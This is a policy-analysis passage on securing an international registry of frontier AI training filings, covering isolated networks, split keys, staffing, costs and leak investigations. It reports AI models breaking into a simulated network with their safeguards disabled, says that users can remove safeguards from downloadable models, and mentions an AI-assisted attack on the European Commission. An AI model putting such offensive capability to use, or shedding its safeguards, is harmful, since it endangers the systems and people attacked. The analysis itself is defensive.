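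GPT-6.2 Astra solved a simulated network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

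Progress had been fast. In May, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded in only 6 of 10 attempts at an easier test, which was to attack a small, undefended network.

The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A hundred such attempts would cost about $17,000, or roughly 0.004% of the $432 million cost of the hypothetical training run.

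The test was easier than attacking a real registry would be in several ways. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such tasks. The network had automatic protection on each computer but no security team watching for intruders, and AISI had disabled one of Windows' defences for technical reasons. A setup error also put the models further inside the network than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

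AISI noted as a limitation that the Zero Energy test network ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now use cloud services. This matters less for a registry, which would resemble the test network more than most companies do if it kept its filings on its own isolated machines. Its best hope would be to prevent attackers from reaching the position where the models started.

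Safeguards on commercial models will not protect a registry for long if people can download similar models, because users can remove safeguards from a model they run themselves. In July, AISI reported that downloadable models were closer behind the leading ones on cyber tasks than in 2025, when they trailed by six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this might not hold for the most recent advances. If the 2025 lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between March and July 2027, probably before any registry opened.

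### Isolated networks and divided keys

The most useful technical defence is to keep filings on a network with no connection to the internet. Developers could submit them through a one-way device that lets data in but physically cannot send any out. The form should accept only numbers and short fixed answers, because a document or spreadsheet can carry malicious software. Staff could read a finding on the isolated network and type it into a separate computer to share it with member states.

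This would be slow, and it conflicts with Haigh's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours and monitor systems continuously, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. On an isolated network, staff have to check each software update and carry it in by hand, which could take days. The delay is acceptable for most flaws, since an outsider can't reach them, but it helps anyone who is already inside.

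Isolating systems from the internet can also fail. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems were reportedly not connected to the internet. A registry would therefore also need to encrypt its data and store the keys separately.

The registry could divide each key among several parties, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. The key corresponds to the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis of a graph. To let any three of five holders rebuild the key, the registry would use a parabola and give each holder a different point on it. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can calculate the key. Two holders learn nothing about the key, because many parabolas pass through their two points and the method uses a form of arithmetic that keeps every possible key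 equally likely.

Suppose each holder has an independent 2% chance of losing their share to a thief in a given year. The chance that a thief obtains at least three shares is about one in 13,000. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, the registry could open a file 99.9% of the time, compared with 77% if it needed all five shares.

Choosing who holds the key shares is a political question. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could block access to evidence against its own developers. One possible arrangement gives one share each to the secretariat, its audit office and three member states without frontier developers. The three states could rebuild a key without the secretariat, but they would still need the encrypted filing from the isolated network.

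Dividing keys protects filings in storage, but a computer has to hold a filing in readable form while an analyst checks it. Gathering three key holders for every check would also be impractical if a low reporting threshold produced dozens of filings a month. The registry could use divided keys for filings on finished training runs and rely on isolation and access controls for filings on runs still under way.

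### Staff from rival countries and companies

Encryption doesn't protect disclosures from insiders who are authorized to read them. The secretariat would need staff who understand frontier training, and nearly all such people work for developers or for the governments of countries that have developers.

Governments often second, or lend, staff to international organisations, which gives poorly funded organisations specialists they could not otherwise hire. But seconded officials usually expect to return to their home government, and that government may decide their next promotion. A registry could let seconded staff work on software, forms and inspection methods while barring them from reading filings. It would then have to pay for its own analysts, at salaries closer to those in industry.

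Background checks help less than they would in a national agency. An international secretariat has no police or intelligence service, so it has to ask a candidate's own country for most of the relevant records. China could help establish that a Chinese candidate was not a criminal, but neither the secretariat nor the United States could rely on its assurance that the candidate did not work for Chinese intelligence. Likewise, neither the secretariat nor China could rely on such an assurance from the United States about an American candidate.

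Staff who leave also take what they know with them. The OPCW generally limits staff to about seven years of service so that they do not become permanent officials. In 2018, its Director-General told the Executive Council that external consultants had studied the effects of this policy. He also mentioned a group of former inspectors whom the organisation had rehired in 2015, which suggests it still needed their expertise.

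If a registry has 50 people who can read filings and a seven-year limit on service, about seven will leave each year. After a decade, former readers would outnumber current ones. Doubling the limit would halve the number who leave each year, but each person would have more time to accumulate secrets, and a foreign government would have more time to approach them.

It is also hard to decide how long former analysts should wait before working for a developer. After a one-year ban, most of the planned release dates they had seen would have passed, but the most valuable training methods would still be valuable. Courts in some places, including California, refuse to enforce most such restrictions. The registry would probably have to pay former analysts during the ban, on the condition that they comply with it.

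### Outside testing and legal protection

CISA itself assessed the chemical database before authorising its use. A registry should have outsiders attack its systems regularly, but if a government's security agency did this, that government could learn about any weaknesses the agency found. Teams from several countries could test the same system and report to the audit office, so that no government was the only one to know about a flaw.

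The registry could also test its defences by using an AI model to attack a copy of its network filled with invented filings. At $168 a run, weekly tests would cost less than $9,000 a year. The larger costs would be keeping the copy accurate and employing enough engineers to fix the weaknesses the tests found. The registry would also need access to a model without the usual safeguards, which it might have to request from a company whose filings it holds.

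Treaties usually protect the premises and archives of international organisations from searches by the host country and orders from its courts. Without that protection, a competitor could sue a developer in the host country and ask a judge to make the registry hand over the filings. The protection works best if the registry owns its computers. If the registry rented space from an American or Chinese cloud company, that company's government could pressure the company to provide access despite the treaty.

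The registry would also depend on the host country's security services, because legal protection does not stop spies. The OPCW (2018) noted in its statement on the Russian operation that the Netherlands, as host country, is responsible for protecting the OPCW's headquarters. Few international secretariats could have found the car used in that operation and arranged the expulsion of its occupants on their own.

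That dependence means the registry may learn of an attack late. The Director-General said that the Dutch foreign ministry briefed him on the operation on 4 October, almost six months after it took place. A host might have good reasons to delay, such as protecting a continuing investigation, but in six months a developer could have planned, trained and released a model. The registry's agreement with its host should require earlier notice of any attack, even if the details come later. The United States and China would each object to the other as host.

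### What adequate security would cost

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sets out five security levels for AI developers, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
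| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion |

A registry whose members include the United States and China would need at least level 4, and level 5 if either government made the filings a top priority. RAND judged that developers could not reach level 5 at the time and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. An American company can ask the US government for that help, but a registry can't ask Washington or Beijing without exposing its defences to one of the governments it most needs to keep out.

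The budgets in the table also predate the latest AI models. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 59 attempts like those in the Zero Energy test, work that would previously have required a team of experts. If safeguards failed or a downloadable model became as capable as the latest ones, someone with a level 2 budget might carry out parts of an attack that RAND would have placed at a higher level.

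RAND's levels concern model weights, whose size makes them much harder to steal than filings. The weights of a model with 10^12 parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. If a developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte an hour, a thief needs about 228 years to extract them. A two-kilobyte filing would take about seven seconds to extract at that rate, and an employee could memorise the important figures. A registry could therefore meet every technical requirement of a high level and still be more exposed to insiders than the developer is.

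Money is another constraint. The OPCW has a regular budget of roughly €80 million a year, which also has to cover its inspections. It planned 241 of these at industrial sites in 2018. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and well over a third of that goes to verification. The costs below are illustrative guesses for a registry that aims for about level 4.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
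|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 40 people at €150,000 each | €6 million |
| Isolated network and secure building | Averaged over their lifetime | €4 million |
| Outside testing | Several national teams and continuous AI tests | €2 million |
| Pay during job restrictions | 7 departing staff for a year each | €1 million |
| Total | | €13 million |

That is about 16% of the OPCW's total spending. Governments might be reluctant to pay it before anything has gone wrong. The OPCW proposed a special fund for IT security in its 2019 budget, after the attempted intrusions in 2018.

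The same sum is small for the developers. If five of them shared it, each would pay €2.6 million a year, less than 1% of the cost of the hypothetical run. But a registry that depended on fees from a few developers might hesitate to accuse one of them of a violation. A levy that member states collected and passed on would weaken that dependence.

### How AI companies file with the European Commission

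The EU has the nearest working example of direct filing. Under the AI Act, developers deal with the European Commission's AI Office without going through a national government. Most leading developers are American, so the Act already requires companies to give technical information to a public body outside their home state's control.

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. The hypothetical cluster would reach that total in less than three days. Since the developer would know this in advance, the notice could be due before training began.

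The AI Office can also demand detailed documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices in training, the data sources, the compute and the length of training. For the most capable models, the documentation also includes the developer's safety tests. If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model and request access to the source code. These powers go well beyond the minimum file proposed earlier for an international registry, but developers keep most of the information until the Commission asks for it.

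Article 78 of the act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need them. The deletion duty would have reduced the amount of data at risk in CISA's chemical database.

The secrecy duty has exceptions. The Commission and national governments can exchange information and issue warnings. They can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. In an international registry, a similar clause could let a filing reach governments the developer never considered. The treaty would need to name the permitted recipients or require the developer's consent.

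Even when firms file directly, their home state can still influence what the registry receives. Under the Code of Practice, developers are expected to give the AI Office unredacted reports on the risks of their most capable models, except where their own national security laws require redactions. A government that wanted to edit filings to an international registry could pass such a law, and the developer would have to obey it.

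The Commission has been able to enforce its information requests since 2 August 2026. A company that ignores a request or answers it with false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge whether the AI Office can keep developers' secrets, particularly because a company might not discover a leak for years.

The European Commission detected a cyberattack on 22 October and temporarily took several applications offline, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). The attackers used a publicly available AI tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) cites a claim by Politico that the tool was ARTEX, Chinese software for testing networks' defences that can direct several AI agents at once.

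On 19 November, a spokesperson said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting the Commission's staff as a whole. Five days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* that the attack had exposed the names and email addresses of people who used EU Academy, a training website. The systems named in these accounts handle training and personnel matters, not developers' files, but a developer deciding whether to trust the AI Office would reasonably ask how well the Commission separates those files from such systems.

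An international registry would lack some of the AI Office's advantages. EU law binds companies directly, and they can challenge the Commission's decisions in an established court. A registry would need each member state to pass a law requiring its developers to file, and to punish any that refused. The EU's members are also close partners, whereas a registry's most important members would be spying on one another.

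### Whether direct filing is worth the risk

One advantage of direct filing over a national filter is that fewer people need to read each filing, because it does not go through officials in the national authority. This advantage disappears if the home state has its own reporting law.

The second advantage is that no government can redact evidence of a violation, so the registry does not need reviewers to compare original filings with edited ones.

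The third advantage of direct reporting is uniform rules. A developer with data centres in several countries would file once, on one form and by one deadline. Competitors could be confident that they were all disclosing the same things, instead of suspecting that a rival's government allowed more redactions.

If firms instead report to their own governments, which pass on only part of the information, a thief can steal less from the international registry. A government can also catch a false filing before it goes abroad. It could find out, for example, that a company has just bought another 20,000 chips, which a distant secretariat may not know. Under direct filing, nobody is obliged to defend a developer's interests if the registry mishandles its information.

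The balance depends mostly on what the filing contains. Sending complete records to a central database would be hard to justify after the Zero Energy results, because a new international body would have trouble reaching even level 4. A short filing is much easier to defend. If developers file only the required fields proposed earlier for a national filter, which give ranges for compute and chips, a thief who copied the whole database would still lack the exact figures needed to calculate any developer's utilisation.

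The developer could send this short filing to its home state and the registry on the same day. Each could then notice if the other altered it, and the home state could warn the registry's secretariat if the filing looked wrong. The exact figures would stay with the developer or at the home state's office, where inspectors could examine them. A registry that began this way could ask for more only after several years of outside tests had given developers some evidence of how well it protects the information it already holds.

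## Responding when a filing leaks

Once a trade secret has leaked, nobody can restore its secrecy, so the registry can only try to stop it spreading further, find and punish whoever disclosed it, and compensate the developer. Stopping the spread is urgent because a secret that has reached one competitor may still have value against the others.

### How the OPCW investigates a leak

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality has a detailed procedure for breaches. If a member state alleges a breach in writing, the Director-General must investigate. The Director-General must also act without an allegation if known facts support a reasonable belief that someone broke the rules. Careless handling counts as a breach if it created a clear risk of disclosure, even if nothing was disclosed.

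The Director-General first decides whether there is a case to answer. If so, investigators can examine documents, interview staff in confidence and ask governments how they handled the information. The procedure provides for consulting a company only if a government nominates the company's representatives.

During the investigation, the Director-General can bar a suspected employee from certain duties or information, stop their pay, or suspend them. If a member state seems responsible, the Director-General can propose protective measures to the Executive Council. An investigation lasting more than three months requires a progress report.

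The final report comes in a full version for those directly involved and an edited version that any member state can request. Under OPCW rules, it should also assess how serious the breach was, including any competitive advantage gained from it.

### Discipline, immunity and liability

Current OPCW staff face discipline under the staff rules. For former staff, the penalties are a written censure, a ban on working for the organisation again, and the loss of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund, an employee savings scheme. A ban on returning would matter little to an analyst who had left for a much higher salary at an AI developer.

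The Director-General can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution after a serious breach, if the investigation has established who was responsible and the breach caused damage. A member state then has to bring the case. If a company caused the leak or profited from it, its government may also have to take legal action.

The OPCW annex exempts the organisation from liability for breaches by its staff, so it does not have to pay the victim. The policy leaves compensation to member states but does not require them to provide any.

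The OPCW used this procedure after an internal document about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared on a website in May 2019. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes an inquiry from July 2019 to February 2020 in which investigators interviewed 29 people. They found Highly Protected files on a USB drive that an inspector had given to university professors. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to see it, and he refused to name them.

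The inquiry concluded that he and a second former inspector had broken the confidentiality rules, but after seven months it could not establish who had sent the document to the website.

The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. The judges agreed that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). The blog rejects Whelan's claims about Douma and notes that the case concerned the disciplinary procedure, not what happened there. Whelan (2026) says the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction, which had barred him for life from returning.

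Tribunals also review whether a penalty is too severe. The UN Appeals Tribunal (2025) dismissed an appeal by a pension fund official who had lost his job for several kinds of misconduct, including giving commercially sensitive information to the media. In another case, summarised by the United Nations, a tribunal found that removing an employee for passing confidential information to an outside colleague was excessive and a written censure would have been enough. An AI registry would have to give suspects a fair hearing even if a developer wanted immediate dismissals.

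### The Confidentiality Commission

A member state that is unhappy with an investigation can take its dispute with the OPCW to the Confidentiality Commission. Governments nominate the commission's 20 members, but the members serve in a personal capacity. The commission can also hear disputes between two member states if both choose it, and any dispute referred to it by the conference of all member states. The OPCW list of members for 2023 to 2025 includes nationals of China, Iran, Russia and Britain, but no American. Frontier developers would want to know who would sit on a similar commission for an AI registry.

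The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with recommendations that neither side has to follow. Two member states can agree in advance to a binding decision, but the policy does not offer this option for a dispute with the organisation itself.

The commission has probably never heard a real case. OPCW (2016) said it had "yet to be called upon" since its creation in 1997. In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) introduced a mock case on conciliation and arbitration and mentioned no real one. A secret case is unlikely because the commission must report to the conference every year on the disputes it considers.

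The lack of cases doesn't prove that the OPCW has kept every secret. Governments may have settled disputes privately, failed to notice leaks, or decided that a non-binding report was not worth the trouble. The annual exercises keep the members familiar with the procedure but cannot show whether a government would accept an unwelcome finding.

### Why a developer would depend on its home state

If an AI registry adopted the OPCW's rules and then leaked a developer's filing, the developer could write to the head of the secretariat but would have no right to an investigation or to the full report. It would have to persuade its home government to complain. The government might refuse because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with the registry, or because one of its own officials might be the source. Even if the government won compensation, international law does not traditionally oblige it to pass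 the money on to the company.

Suing the registry would probably fail as well, because international organisations are generally immune from suit in national courts. In 2016, a US appeals court upheld the United Nations' immunity in a lawsuit brought by people who blamed its peacekeepers for Haiti's cholera epidemic.

Some international organisations have less immunity from lawsuits in the United States. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, had only the immunity of a foreign government, which does not cover commercial activity. But a developer would struggle to persuade a court that collecting reports under a treaty was commercial.

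An employee accused of leaking could therefore appeal to a tribunal, as Whelan did, but the company whose secrets leaked could not.

### Suing the leaker or a competitor

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, both from 2016, a developer whose filing leaks can sue a person who disclosed its trade secret in breach of a duty. It can also sue a competitor that used the secret and knew, or should have known, that it came from such a breach. A court can order the competitor to stop using the secret and to pay damages. American courts can award additional damages of up to twice that amount if the misuse was wilful and malicious.

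| Who the developer might sue | What it could win | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Registry employee who leaked the filing | Damages and an order not to disclose more | Immunity, and too little money to cover the loss |
| Hacker | Damages | Identifying and reaching the hacker |
| Competitor that used the information | Damages and an order to stop using it | Proving where the competitor got it |
| Foreign government that passed it on | Usually nothing | State immunity |
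| The registry | Usually nothing | Immunity and the non-liability rule |

The competitor is usually the most promising defendant because it has money and may have gained from the leak. But a competitor can lawfully work out a fact from satellite images or job advertisements, and it will probably claim that it did. Such cases take years. Motorola sued the Chinese radio manufacturer Hytera in 2017 over documents that engineers had taken about nine years earlier. A jury awarded Motorola roughly $765 million in 2020, and appeals continued for years.

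Courts might not treat every leaked field as a trade secret. An influential American definition from 1939 excluded information about single, short-lived events in a business, and the start date of a training run would probably have fallen under that exclusion. Modern statutes dropped it, but the developer would still have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to keep the date secret and that the date had commercial value.

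### Remedies an AI registry could add

The treaty could let developers complain directly to the registry's audit office and take unresolved claims to binding arbitration, which international organisations already accept in many supplier contracts. A developer might abuse this right to find out who checks its filings and what they suspect, so the audit office should tell the developer whether a breach occurred and what leaked, but not share the checking staff's notes.

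A compensation fund could pay without requiring the developer to prove that anyone was careless. Treaties on nuclear accidents similarly make the operator of a nuclear plant pay for damage regardless of fault, usually up to a limit, and require it to carry insurance.

A single breach could empty a small compensation fund. Suppose the registry promises each of five developers €20 million if its filings leak, and there is a 2% chance each year of a breach that exposes all five. The average cost is €2 million a year, but at that rate the registry would need 50 years to save the €100 million it would owe after one breach. It would therefore need insurance or a guarantee from member states. Insurance might not be enough, because many cyber policies exclude some attacks by governments, which are among the registry's most likely attackers.

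Developers could exaggerate their losses, or leak an outdated filing to collect compensation. Fixed payments for each type of field would limit exaggeration and spare an honest developer from revealing more secrets to prove its loss. The payment should be smaller than the field's likely value, and should be made only if an independent panel finds that the leak probably came from the registry. The secretariat should not decide this, because it would have a financial reason to blame someone else.

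Giving each reader a differently worded copy could help identify the source of a leak. If a document has ten places where either of two phrases would do, the registry can produce 2^10, or 1,024, versions. A short filing made up of numbers has few such places, however, and changing the numbers would make the filing false. The registry could instead plant a few invented filings and record who saw each one.

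Readers could defeat the marks by comparing copies, and someone could leak a colleague's copy to frame them. A mark should therefore be a reason to investigate a person, not proof of guilt. Marks would also have helped little in the Douma case, because the inspector had written the leaked document himself.

Access records can narrow the search for a leaker even when copies of the filings are unmarked. Suppose 10 of a registry's 50 analysts read each filing, and one analyst leaks three filings. Nine innocent colleagues will have read the first. If the registry assigns filings at random, on average fewer than two of them will also have read the second, and 0.3 will have read all three. More suspects would remain if the same team handled all of a developer's filings.

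A deadline for warning developers would give them a chance to limit the damage. The OPCW must notify the governments involved immediately after the Director-General decides to investigate, but its policy does not set a number of days for that decision. EU data-protection law generally gives organisations 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell a regulator. An AI registry could adopt the same limit for telling the developer and its home state.

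Early warnings can also tip off the leaker, and a hostile government could publicise every false alarm to discredit the registry. Investigators could ask the audit office to delay a warning once, for perhaps 14 days. A longer delay would let the secretariat hide an embarrassing breach.

Finally, developers could have the right to stop sending sensitive information after a breach. This would give the registry a strong reason to fix its security, but it would also be the easiest remedy to abuse. A government that wanted to stop reporting could invent or cause a leak. Iran's unproven allegations against the IAEA show why the accuser shouldn't decide whether a breach occurred.

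Even a short suspension of all filings would be dangerous. The hypothetical cluster described earlier passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so a developer could complete a training run above that limit during a one-month pause. The right to suspend should therefore cover only the type of field that leaked. Developers would still have to send the required fields and a hash of the full record on time. The suspension could end after 14 days unless the independent panel found credible evidence of a breach. If it did, the suspension could end after 60 days unless the panel renewed it.

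### A leaked start date, from discovery to remedy

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical run plans to start training on 1 March. On 12 February, a customer forwards the developer a sales presentation in which a competitor says that the developer will start training on 1 March and cannot release its next model before the summer.

The registry's database contains only the quarter. The exact date is in the full record at the home state's office, where four registry analysts have read it. Another 246 people know the date: 200 of the developer's employees, 30 people at its cloud provider and 16 national officials. If all 250 people were equally likely to have disclosed it, the chance that the source was a registry analyst would be 1.6%.

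But the presentation's notes call the run "Heron", a codename that only the four analysts use. Someone could have learned the codename from an analyst, but the registry is now the obvious place to start looking.

Under the OPCW's rules, the developer would first have to convince its government to make a formal allegation. If the government did so on 20 February and the investigation began on 25 February, the three-month progress report would be due on 25 May, five days before training ends. If the inquiry took seven months, as the Douma inquiry did, it would finish in late September, and the developer might already have released the model by then.

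Under the additional remedies, the developer complains directly on 13 February. That day, the audit office preserves the access records and suspends the four analysts' access to filings. Within 72 hours, it warns other developers whose plans the same analysts have read. On 27 February, the independent panel finds that the leak probably came from the registry.

The developer considers postponing the run to make the leaked date useless. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle costs $4.8 million a day, so the developer keeps to its plan. It tightens security at the data centre and avoids announcing a release date.

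The developer also writes to the competitor to say that the date came from a confidential filing, so the competitor cannot later claim ignorance. A court orders the competitor to preserve its documents and stop using the date in sales material, but it cannot make the competitor's managers forget the date. They may already have moved their own launch from July to June, and the developer would have to prove that they did so because of the leak. If the developer could prove $10 million in lost sales, an American court could award that amount and, for wilful and malicious misuse, up to $20 million more.

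Meanwhile, the investigators find messages in which one analyst gave the date to the competitor while negotiating for a job there. After a hearing, the registry dismisses the analyst and waives immunity so that the host country can prosecute. The fund pays the developer a fixed €2 million, which the developer must repay if it later recovers its losses in court.

For its next run, the developer keeps the exact dates at its own site for up to 60 days, in a sealed record that inspectors can still open. It continues to report the quarter and the compute band.

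If the presentation had contained only the date, the panel probably could not have told whether the leak came from the registry or the developer. The fund would have paid nothing, the right to suspend would have lapsed after 14 days, and the developer would have had to rely on its case against the competitor.
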